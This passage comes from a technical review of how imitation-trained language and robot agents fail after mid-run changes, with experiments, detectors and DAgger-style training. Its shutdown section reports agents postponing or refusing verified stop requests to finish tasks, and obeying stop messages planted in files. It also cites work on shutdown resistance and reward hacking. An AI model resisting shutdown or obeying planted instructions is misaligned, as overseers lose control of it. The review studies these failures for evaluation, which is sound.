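| Original, with the mistake | 50.1% |
| Original plus a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note with the mistake and the right value | 65.8% |
| Mistake rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The last two versions both contain the right value, yet the correction helped performance while the false success hurt it. If agents just copied values from the record, the false success should have done better than the original, which shows only the wrong value. Agents may instead treat the record as a list of finished work and leave that slot alone, but this could explain at most part of the loss, since most of it came from other slots. The apparent author may also have mattered, because the correction came from the user and the false success from the agent itself.

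In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the environment as well. They took runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and stopped each one just after the agent had written to a database. They then varied separately whether the record reported success or failure, and whether the database contained the change. The two models completed these shares of tasks:

| Result in the record | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
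|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

Both false records lowered success. When the original command had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs where the record falsely reported a failure, compared with 4% where it correctly reported success. The interaction had the same sign in all eight models tested, though it was not clearly different from zero in the smallest, GPT-4o-mini. Strong models evidently rely on the record rather than checking the database each time. Testers who edit a line should therefore report whether the edited line still matches the environment, since the same edit can help when it matches and hurt when it doesn't.

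### Three explanations compared

The models may do badly after mistakes because their training contained few examples of recovery. This cannot explain most of Gumaan's effect, since the call became much more likely even after a neutral reply, when there was no visible failure to recover from. But it could explain why the meaning term is weak, because training that seldom shows an error followed by a different call does little to make the failed call less likely.

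*When to Intervene?* (2026) offers indirect support. In their own runs, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors when they had already recovered from the same type of error, compared with 47.5% when the earlier error was of a different type. The earlier recovery may have served as an example. But some types of error are easy to recover from, so agents would often recover from both errors even if the first recovery had no effect on the second. Deleting the earlier recovery from the record and rerunning the agent would show whether it had an effect.

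Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, and this general copying fits Gumaan's results best. It predicts that the exact wording matters, that a second copy makes things worse, and that the error message matters little. It fits the running-sum task poorly, because each turn needs a new number and repeating an old total would seldom produce the observed errors. It also doesn't predict the harm from the false successes in Pakhomov and colleagues' study.

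A third possibility is that the model infers from a record full of mistakes that whoever wrote it is unreliable, and so produces more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors. This would explain why large models remain susceptible, since they are better at predicting how a text continues. This inference is roughly the reverse of self-delusion, in which a model treats its own actions as if an expert had chosen them.

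There is some evidence that the apparent author matters. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Chen and colleagues moved a false claim, with its wording unchanged, from the model's own reasoning to another role, such as the user or a tool. Models then corrected it 23 to 93 points more often. However, the experiment tested whether models notice an existing mistake, not whether they make new ones. A closer test would repeat the running sum with the same wrong answers attributed to a different model. If the inference about the writer causes the drop in accuracy, accuracy should recover.

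The planted errors could also all be the same, with every addition ten too high. A model that continues the pattern would then make its next addition ten too high, while a model imitating a generally careless writer would make errors of many sizes. On current evidence, copying is the most likely cause of repeated calls in very small models, and continuing the record in some broader way is the most likely cause of the errors in the running sum.

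### Testing an agent trained by imitation

All of these studies used existing models, and none compared a model before and after fine-tuning on agent demonstrations. The effects therefore occur without such training. A tester can find out whether demonstrations made the effects worse by making the same edits for the model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the two drops in performance, as with renamed commands.

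Editing the record can also help explain why the WebShop agent issued another `click` after `click[delft]` failed and it read that it should use `press`. Suppose the tester replaces the failed command with a plain description and leaves the correction in place. If the agent now uses `press`, it had probably been copying its own command. If it still uses `click`, the habit is in its weights. The tester can also change the failed command to `tap[delft]`, a name that appears in no demonstration. If the agent then issues another `tap`, it is copying from the record.

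Corrective gain can be added to such a test with little extra work. Measuring it requires the model's token probabilities on a few hundred records but no free runs, so a developer can do it at each checkpoint during fine-tuning. If demonstrations without failures weaken an agent's response to errors, the meaning term should become less negative, or more positive, as training goes on. If they mainly strengthen copying, the copying term should grow.

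## Changing the scene or the instruction midway

An evaluator can also change the world or the goal after the agent has started. For example, someone moves a mug to a drawer, the user now wants it on a shelf, or an operator tells the agent to stop. The agent's earlier steps were right when it took them, but its plan no longer fits the new situation.

After a change midway, the right response may be to look again, undo a step or stop, and undisturbed demonstrations contain few examples of any of these. If nothing moves unless the expert moves it, the expert has no reason to check a location twice. An expert who knows the final goal from the start rarely has to undo a step, such as by taking a mug back out of the coffee machine. If an expert did stop when asked, the task would be unfinished, so a filter that keeps only successful runs would discard the demonstration.

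### An object that moves during the run

The clearest comparison comes from robotics. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to put an object on a plate. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, a language model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs arm movements. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 runs of a motion-planning program. Another started from 140 demonstrations and then learned by reinforcement learning, with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it.

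In one test, the simulator moved the object to a random new place on the table at the fifth step. Neither copy had met this in training. The table shows the percentage of successful runs in this test and some others:

| Change in the test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Unfamiliar table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Object and plate start in unfamiliar places | 56.8 | 80.7 |
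| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moves at step five | 28.6 | 74.5 |

Moving the object lowered the supervised policy's score by 49.5 points and the other policy's by 19.3. The supervised policy carried on towards the object's old position, although it receives only the current image and so had no record of that position. It was probably relying on the pose of its arm, which helped to predict the next movement in the demonstrations because the arm was always on its way to the object. The low score with an unfamiliar starting pose fits this explanation, since the object never moved in that test.

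Liu and colleagues also plotted where the gripper went during training. Under reinforcement learning it covered more of the workspace and turned to more angles, while the demonstrations clustered along the planner's routes. The reinforcement-learning policy had missed grasps and tried again, which gave it practice in situations much like those that arise when the target moves. This wider coverage plausibly explains its advantage, but the comparison can't prove it, because the two policies also differed in training method and in how well they did without any disturbance.

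A language-model agent has the additional problem that its record still places the mug on the table.

### A new instruction for a robot

In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three robot policies on 5,000 scripted demonstrations of five skills, such as pushing and stacking cubes, and then switched the instruction partway through a run. Average success was between 88% and 98% without a switch, but 18.3%, 18.6% and 35.5% with one. All three policies failed every time the new instruction was to place a different cube in a different bin. But they succeeded in 85% to 91% of runs when the instruction changed from placing a cube to pushing the same cube, so they could follow a new instruction in some states.

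In a second set of tests, the simulator disturbed the scene during long household tasks. Six policies recovered in 41% to 65% of runs when the gripper opened and dropped the object, but in only 3% to 44% when the simulator moved the object 12 centimetres before the grasp. A drop may be easier to recover from because the object often lies just below an open gripper, as it did before the robot first picked it up.

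The study's rules for a fair injection would also suit tests of language-model agents:

- The new instruction must be possible from the state that the old one has produced. All five skills use the same table and objects, so a switch changes only the instruction.
- The timing follows each policy's own speed. A switch comes at 30%, 55% or 75% of the shortest time the policy needs for the first task when undisturbed. One policy can push a cube in 42 steps and another needs 61. A switch at step 45 could come after the first had finished, but would be about three-quarters of the way through for the second.
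- A physical change should affect only its target. The moved object must stay within reach and touch nothing except the table. If tipping an object shifts a neighbour by more than 5 centimetres, the program rejects the attempt.
- A change meant to precede contact must do so. If the gripper comes within 6 centimetres of the object too early, the change happens at once.
- A run is invalid if the switch never happens or if the new goal is already met, and another run replaces it.

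Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't change the policy's weights. A program detects unusual activity inside the model and works out how the policy would have continued from a recent familiar state. It then moves the arm, and some objects if necessary, to a point on that path and returns control to the policy. Average success after a switched instruction rose to between 83% and 93%. The policies evidently had the skills they needed and failed because of the state they were in.

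The remedy also raised success after an object had moved, but this is weaker evidence because the program always reverses the intervention by putting the object named in the instruction back in place. A user who had moved the mug on purpose would not want that.

### A new instruction for a web agent

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested general-purpose language models on 165 web tasks. They split each task's instruction into two messages. The first left out a requirement, contained a mistake or added an unwanted condition, and the second corrected it. They let the model finish a run with only the first message, then replayed that run and interrupted it 60% of the way through with the second.

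The control runs receive only the first message, but the checker scores them against the final goal. On the 165 tasks where the second message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 with that message and 22 without it, so the model used the update. Measuring how much the delay reduced completions would require another control that receives the full instruction from the start.

In one task, the agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the trip starts from a place called Randyland. To succeed, the agent must change the starting point in the form and recalculate the times before it answers. A failing agent may acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in place and report times for the wrong route, so an acknowledgement is poor evidence that the agent has adapted.

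### Requests to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, turn recorded coding runs into tests of whether an agent stops when told to. They cut a run at a sampled point, insert a request to stop and record how the model responds, while blocking any further work on the task. The request takes one of six forms:

- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer
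- a production incident that needs the resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- a cancelled task
- a warning that the token budget is nearly used up

The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature. The study covers seven models, 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks) and 50 recorded sessions of real developers. It uses ten insertion points for each task and form of request, for a total of 63,000 tests.

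The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, which rose to 27.5% when the request cited a production incident. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set.

These rates leave out replies that neither stop nor do any work on the task, such as malformed ones. In a smaller set of tests without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues counted every reply that did not register a stop. Comparing the published rates for the two conditions is therefore misleading. The table gives percentages for Terminal-Bench, with the last two columns counted in the same way:

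| Model | Published rate, with signature check | No stop registered, with signature check | No stop registered, without signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 26.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 28.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 23.0 |

Six of the models still registered a stop more often when they could check the signature, though the gain is smaller for Qwen and Fable 5 than the published rates suggest. DeepSeek registered a stop much less often. The signature check comes with detailed rules for the reply, and a stop in the wrong format does not register, so some of these failures may have been attempts to stop that were recorded as invalid actions.

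### Not recognising and not complying

An agent that continues after a genuine instruction to stop may not have recognised the instruction, or it may have recognised it and given its task priority. The rate of non-compliance does not distinguish between these two causes.

The reasons agents gave for not complying help somewhat in choosing between the two explanations. Biyani and colleagues had another model label these reasons. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 38.6% of non-compliant replies and put the task first in 22.0%. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in 52.1% of non-compliant replies, so those replies fit either explanation.

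Other replies show a misreading of the instruction. The token-budget warning also told Kimi K3 to stop immediately, but it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) distinguishes requests for a faster answer from changes to the task itself. Kimi seems to have mistaken an order to stop for a request to hurry.

Some agents accepted the request but chose the wrong command. In the developer sessions, 18.5% of the labelled non-compliant replies agreed to stop but issued the command to postpone. The plain instruction to stop had the highest rate of non-compliance in these sessions, but 46.2% of the labelled non-compliant replies to it contained this same mistake.

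The signature check provides stronger evidence. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed the request, so doubt about the sender is unlikely to explain them. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". It had evidently interpreted the request correctly but gave priority to finishing its task. On Terminal-Bench, only 11.4% of non-compliant replies followed a confirmed check, so most of them fit either explanation.

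The balance between the two explanations can also change during a run. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of the recorded run to 2.9% in the last, mostly because it called fewer requests suspicious. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%, and across the models, claims to be nearly finished were more common late in these runs. A test with a single insertion point would miss both trends.

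Rewording the request does not fully separate the explanations either. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes resisted shutdown. The model's reasoning showed that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, and it stopped resisting once the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority. A commenter objected that the model may have seen an advantage in avoiding shutdown, but not one strong enough to override an explicit instruction. The result fits both explanations, since a clearer instruction can remove a confusion or outweigh a preference. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also found that compliance depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt.

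The ShutdownMod tests used general-purpose models, so they don't measure the effect of imitation. If an agent's demonstrations all end with a finished task, it would probably continue without comment, which is the behaviour whose cause is hardest to identify.

### Agents that look safe by mistake

An agent can also stop for the wrong reason. Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's message in files and query results that the agent reads. In these runs, the correct response was to keep working. Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Qwen in none. Gemini's good record on genuine requests may therefore come partly from obeying any text that tells it to stop.

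Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a more complete misunderstanding. They made a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzles that researchers built in 2017 to test reinforcement-learning agents. In one puzzle, a tile marked `I` may shut the agent down on its way to the goal, and a safe agent neither avoids the tile nor disables the switch. The models saw the map and the available moves but no explanation of the symbols.

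Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, about the maximum, on the hidden measure of safety. It had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after being shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

A low score in this puzzle is also hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini scored −45.92 for safety and −46.55 for ordinary reward, close to what an agent would score by wandering for all 50 steps and losing one point per step. The model probably failed to find the goal, which is different from resisting interruption. To find out whether either model would accept being shut down, a tester would at least have to explain what the tile does and run the puzzle again.

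## Deciding whether unfamiliar states caused the failure

An agent that fails after an intervention has usually met an unfamiliar state, but something else may have caused the failure. The intervention may have made the task harder or the record longer, or the agent may lack a skill that it would need in familiar states too. To find the cause, a tester can measure how far the agent's state was from those in its demonstrations, then run comparisons in which the possible causes would produce different results.

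### Measuring the shift between two sets of runs

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to measure how far students' records had moved from their expert's. An embedding model converted the record at each turn into 4,096 numbers, giving similar records similar numbers. For each turn, the researchers fitted one Gaussian distribution to a group of student records and another to a group of expert records. The squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussians is

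$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\right).$$

The average student and expert records are $\mu_S$ and $\mu_E$, and the covariance matrices $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_E$ describe how the records spread around those averages. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When each record is a single number, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the expert records have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the student records have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

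The data came from 10 software problems, with 50 rollouts per model. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed very close to each other, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain why the distance rose sharply between turns 10 and 30.

Each Gaussian was fitted to only ten records, far too few to estimate a spread in 4,096 dimensions, so the distances mean little except in comparison with the expert's baseline. Runs also end at different turns, so the figures for late turns may come from fewer runs on harder problems. In an intervention test, it is useful to compare disturbed and control runs at the same point and measure the distance to the demonstrations for both.

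Li and colleagues, in their work on DAgger, measured drift by the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid c)}{\pi_e(v \mid c)}.$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$ after the text $c$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_e$ is the teacher. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Averaged over the student's own rollouts, it ended at about 0.10 with DAgger-style training and 0.126 with supervised fine-tuning. DAgger-style training also produced the better agent.

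Reverse KL measures disagreement with the teacher, which can be harmless, rather than distance from the training data. For example, if the teacher is equally likely to open either of two drawers and the student always opens the first, the divergence at that choice is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The average can also hide a fatal error. A divergence of 5 on one token out of 200 adds only 0.025 to the average, about as much as the difference between the two training methods. A tester should therefore report the divergence on the turns just after the intervention separately. Computing the measure also requires the teacher's token probabilities, and the teacher is a poor standard if it too performs badly in the states the student reaches.

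### Detectors that score a single state

A detector scores each state or run as it occurs. Researchers usually report its quality as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

The score that takes the least compute is the agent's uncertainty about its own action. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,411 steps from 100 ALFWorld runs and used GPT-5.2 to label each step as correct or incorrect. The entropy of the action's tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, identified incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for the entropy of the reasoning before the action.

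This score is least useful for habits learned from demonstrations, because an agent that repeats a failed `take` out of habit may be very confident. *TRACER* (2026) notes that token-level confidence can remain high while an agent loops or misuses tools, and *AlphaDiana* (2026) found long, incorrect runs with low average entropy.

Signals from early in a run are also weak predictors of failure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on research tasks that required many searches. The models' stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but no signal exceeded 0.60 at the halfway point. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first was a poor predictor of the outcome.

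Likelihood can also measure unfamiliarity directly. Zhang (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared how probable a text is under a fine-tuned model and under the original model. A text that fine-tuning has made much more probable resembles the fine-tuning data. Zhang tested the method on standalone texts, such as questions to a specialised system. The method may work less well on tool replies, because developers often leave those out of the training loss.

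Detectors for robots trained by imitation commonly measure the distance from a new state to the nearest training state. One detector tested in *Rewind-IL* (2026) groups the embeddings of successful runs into 64 clusters and measures a new state's distance from the nearest cluster centre. Other robotics work allows for unfamiliar states that do no harm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines its novelty score over a window of steps, because recent policies can often handle brief or mild unfamiliarity. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a vision-language model that filters out harmless scene changes.

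Distance scores can also mislead on text. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several on single texts, using the internal activations of small language models. One separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. Another ranked hate speech as slightly more normal than ordinary text (AUROC 0.444), although a classifier using the same features could tell them apart. The hateful texts were centred farther from the reference texts but clustered so tightly that many had small distances. An agent's record grows every turn, so a distance detector may mostly measure how long the run has lasted.

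A third approach trains several models and treats their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tried this with three models that predicted what a simulated robot would see as it pushed a block. When the floor became slippery, the prediction error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement fell by 23%. A change of lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The models' predictions didn't take into account how the block responded to a push, so a change in that response didn't make them disagree. Several language models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations could likewise all wrongly predict that `take` will work. The gap between the predicted and the observed next frame did rise on the slippery floor, roughly doubling. For agents, the equivalent would be to measure how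 improbable the environment's reply was, given the record.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers on internal activations, called probes, predict failure from the first round of a run, but such a probe may only be recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two software tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A detector that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but it can't distinguish between two runs of the same task.

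When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, probes on the first ten turns averaged about 0.51 for both models. Record length could be predicted almost perfectly from the same activations. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) reached up to 0.95 with classifiers trained separately for each task, so runs of one task can contain a strong signal of success or failure. Training on other runs of the same task probably helps, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the signal grew later in the run. In an intervention test, a tester should compare scores only within one task and one condition, because otherwise a detector can do well just by recognising the intervention.

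None of these scores measures how hard a state is to handle. The new reply formats were far from the demonstrations but barely affected Lv and colleagues' fine-tuned agent. A state very close to the demonstrations can still cause failure. For example, if `take` falsely reports success, the record may match a demonstration word for word, which leaves a detector that reads only the record with no basis for flagging it. When testers have designed the intervention themselves, a plain text search of the demonstrations for the same situation is often more informative than a detector.

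### Comparisons that separate the causes

A tester also knows when the intervention happened, which helps considerably because detectors are poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. *TrajAD* (2026), a detector trained on faulty runs, identified such runs in an unfamiliar domain with an F1 score (which combines missed faults and false alarms) of 83%, but it found the exact step in only 38% of cases.

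The basic comparison, as in the PIPE tests, is between a model's performance drop before imitation training and its drop afterward. If the drops are equal, the demonstrations didn't create the weakness, although they may have failed to repair it.

In a teacher takeover, the tester stops the run after the intervention and lets the teacher continue from the same environment and record. Lauffer and colleagues describe a student that failed to locate a bug for 29 turns before the teacher took over, found it and fixed it. Such a success shows that the state was recoverable, but not that unfamiliarity had stopped the student, since the teacher may be more skilled. Returning control to the student after the difficult part is more informative. If the student then finishes as often as usual, it had the skills for the rest of the task.

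Takeover experiments also need controls. In ReDAct, a small model solved 68.3% of ALFWorld tasks alone and 80.8% when GPT-5.2 chose the action at uncertain steps. When GPT-5.2 chose at random steps instead, the success rate was still 77.0%. Much of the gain therefore came from having a stronger model choose some of the actions, regardless of whether the small model was uncertain at those steps.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of help, including an action from a stronger model, at every step before the last in 1,864 runs. The steps where one kind of help worked best were largely unrelated to the steps where another did. Every kind also lowered the average score when given at a random step of a run that would have succeeded without it. A tester should therefore choose the takeover point in advance and include runs that the agent would have completed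 alone.

An error-free record of equal length, like those in the running-sum tests, shows how much of the loss is due to length alone.

Strengthening the intervention is useful only if it changes how unfamiliar the state is without making the task much harder. Moving the mug to a more distant drawer changes both unfamiliarity and difficulty. A better design keeps the mug's final position the same and varies how much of the move contradicts the agent's record. The teacher's success rate at each strength shows how much the difficulty has changed.

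The most direct test is to add a few examples of the intervened state to the training data and, as a control, give a second copy of the model the same number of extra ordinary demonstrations. The evaluation uses objects and rooms absent from the new examples. Missing coverage was probably the cause if a few examples restore most of the lost performance, but if many are necessary, the agent may have been learning a new skill.

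| Rival cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Missing skill | The agent also fails when the same skill is needed in a familiar state, but the teacher succeeds |
| Long context | Success falls as much with an error-free record of equal length and no intervention |
| Harder task | The teacher and the untrained model lose about as much as the agent does |
| Copying | Success returns when a neutral description replaces the failed command in the record |
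| Unfair test | A scripted solution that uses only visible information fails, or the grader rejects correct final states |

Missing skill is the hardest of these to establish, because an agent can know something without acting on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that models moving through grid worlds often represented the state and the value of actions more reliably than their behaviour showed. Asking an agent where an object is can show whether it has that information, but if it answers correctly and then acts wrongly, the cause of the failure is still unknown.

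### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tuned a model on 3,000 demonstrations of household tasks, and a tester runs it on 200 games with a limit of 50 steps each. In the main condition, the tester moves a mug from the table to a closed drawer after the agent has read that it is on the table. The tester adds two conditions with different amounts of shift, and also runs the teacher and the non-fine-tuned model on the same games.

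| Condition (invented success rates) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug stays on the table | 45% | 80% | 94% |
| Mug moves to the drawer before the agent sees it | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| Mug moves to the drawer after the agent sees it | 39% | 38% | 88% |
| Mug moves again after the agent finds it | 34% | 19% | 84% |

The tester first checks whether the test is fair by running a script that opens the drawers in order. The script finishes all 200 games of the main condition within the limit, and the grader accepts the results, so the test is fair.

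In the main condition, the fine-tuned agent loses 42 points, while the teacher and the untrained model each lose 6. The fine-tuned agent's loss is 36 points larger than the untrained model's, with a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The harder task accounts for perhaps 6 points of the loss.

The second and third rows are the most informative. In both, the mug ends up in the same drawer and the agent has to search for it. When the agent finds an empty table, it searches and usually succeeds, so it knows how to search. When it has already read that the mug is on the table, its success rate is 36 points lower, although the teacher's is only 3 points lower. The demonstrations contain many empty tables but only four cases in which `take` failed on an object the expert had just seen.

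The tester then checks the effect of record length by leaving the mug in place and starting the agent from an error-free record as long as the records at the end of the failed runs. The agent solves 77% of the games, so length lowers the success rate by about 3 percentage points.

Many failed runs contain repeated `take` commands, which the agent may be copying from earlier in the run. The tester first keeps the failed command and changes the reply from "Nothing happens" to a statement that the mug is no longer on the table. Success rises from 38% to 46%. Also replacing the command with a neutral description raises success to 52%. The last 6 points are the estimated effect of copying, but their standard error is about 5 points, so the effect may be zero. If the tester had changed both lines at once, the estimate would have wrongly included the benefit of the clearer reply.

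Next, the tester has the teacher take over all 200 runs at the first failed `take`, including those the agent would have completed. The teacher finishes 87% of them, almost the same as when it plays the whole game. If the teacher returns control as soon as it has the mug, the agent finishes 78%. The agent can therefore do the rest of the task, and the drop in success arises between the failed command and getting the mug.

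Finally, the developer trains two new versions of the agent. One gets 60 extra demonstrations in which an object other than a mug disappears after the expert has seen it, and the other gets 60 extra ordinary demonstrations. In the main condition, the version trained on disappearances solves 71% of the games and the other solves 40%. With the mug left in place, the version trained on disappearances solves 79%, so the intervention lowers its success rate by 8 points, compared with 42 for the original agent and 6 for the teacher.

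The tester can reasonably conclude that most of the original loss came from a kind of state that the demonstrations hardly covered. Each version was trained only once, so the developer should repeat both runs before relying on the size of the improvement. The diagnosis would have been different if the second row had shown the agent solving only 40% of the games when it found an empty table. The same 42-point loss would then have suggested that the agent had never learned to search.

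## Training on states the agent itself reaches

If an agent fails because its demonstrations don't cover the states it reaches, more demonstrations of the usual kind will help little. A developer can instead collect training data in those states. Methods differ in who acts during collection and in what the developer needs to use them.

| Method | Who acts during collection | What the developer needs |
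|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | The teacher | Complete teacher runs |
| DAgger | A mixture of student and teacher | A teacher action for every turn |
| Teacher completion | The student, then the teacher to the end | Long teacher continuations, and usually a checker |
| Short continuations | The student, then the teacher for a few turns | A few teacher turns per run |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's token probabilities |
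| Corrections with hidden information | The student | A teacher, and facts the student can't see |
| Early experience | The student, for one step from each demonstrated state | Demonstrations, and an environment that can return to their states |
| Reinforcement learning | The student | A reward and many attempts |

A developer who can query a stronger model will usually start with methods in which that model, as the teacher, supplies actions, because even a closed model behind a paid interface can supply them. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities, which few closed models provide. Early experience and reinforcement learning don't require a teacher to label the student's states.

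### DAgger, turn by turn

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, works as follows:

1. The developer trains a student on ordinary demonstrations.
2. The student and teacher run new tasks together. In round $i$, the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the student with probability $1-\beta_i$.
3. The teacher names the action it would take in every state of these runs, including the states where the student acted.
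4. The developer adds the new state–action pairs to all the earlier data and retrains the student.
5. The next round uses the new student and a smaller $\beta_i$.

Suppose the student repeats `take mug 1` after the command fails. The repeated command stays in the record, but the label for that state is the teacher's choice, such as `open drawer 1`. The training loss now includes states that no expert would have reached, and the linear bound requires a low error rate on those states.

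Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to coding agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using Qwen3-Coder-30B as the teacher. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted. The teacher took 100% of turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three. Each round had 512 runs. The researchers dropped runs that ended without a valid patch and trained the student on the teacher's labels for the rest.

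In another version, the student acts alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes the run. The teacher again labels every turn. The table shows the percentage of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent resolved.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
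| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The turn-by-turn mixture beat supervised fine-tuning by 4.4 points at 4B and 6.4 at 8B. If the results are independent, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so the 4B gain alone could be due to chance, although the mixture did better at both sizes.

The amount of data also differed. Supervised fine-tuning used 684 runs, all of which passed the tests, while DAgger could draw on up to 2,560 runs and kept any with a valid patch. With equal numbers of training samples, DAgger reached 26% on 100 of the tasks, while fine-tuning peaked at 20% and ended at 19%. On-policy distillation is the closest control in the table because it used the same number of rounds, runs per round and optimiser settings as DAgger. Reinforcement learning used a different set of only 293 tasks, so its low scores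 are weak evidence about the method.

It is unclear how much of DAgger's gain came from covering the student's own states. With the teacher taking 60% of turns, the student's streaks last 1.7 turns on average, and the student has a 1% chance of taking the next five turns in a row. The best agent's training data therefore contained almost no states that follow a long series of student mistakes. The version in which the student acted alone for up to 40 turns had many such states but did slightly worse. Frequent help from the teacher may have mattered by keeping the runs productive enough to yield useful labels.

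### Letting the teacher finish

When the student acts in DAgger, nobody carries out the teacher's suggestion, so its result is unknown. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* proposes a way to check the outcome. The student starts the run, and the teacher takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and works to the end. Before the teacher continues, software rewrites the earlier turns in the teacher's own format for tool calls, and the teacher isn't told that another model wrote them. The developer keeps only the runs that pass the tests.

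In the larger of their two experiments, Lauffer and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then compared several sets of additional data, with the same Claude model as the teacher:

| Additional training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 teacher completions and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
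| 961 teacher completions and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |

The last row uses slightly fewer runs than the second, so the extra 4 points don't come from more runs. However, the standard error on 500 tasks is again about 3 points. The smaller mixture supports the result, since the agent trained on it resolved 23 more tasks than one trained on 2,000 demonstrations alone.

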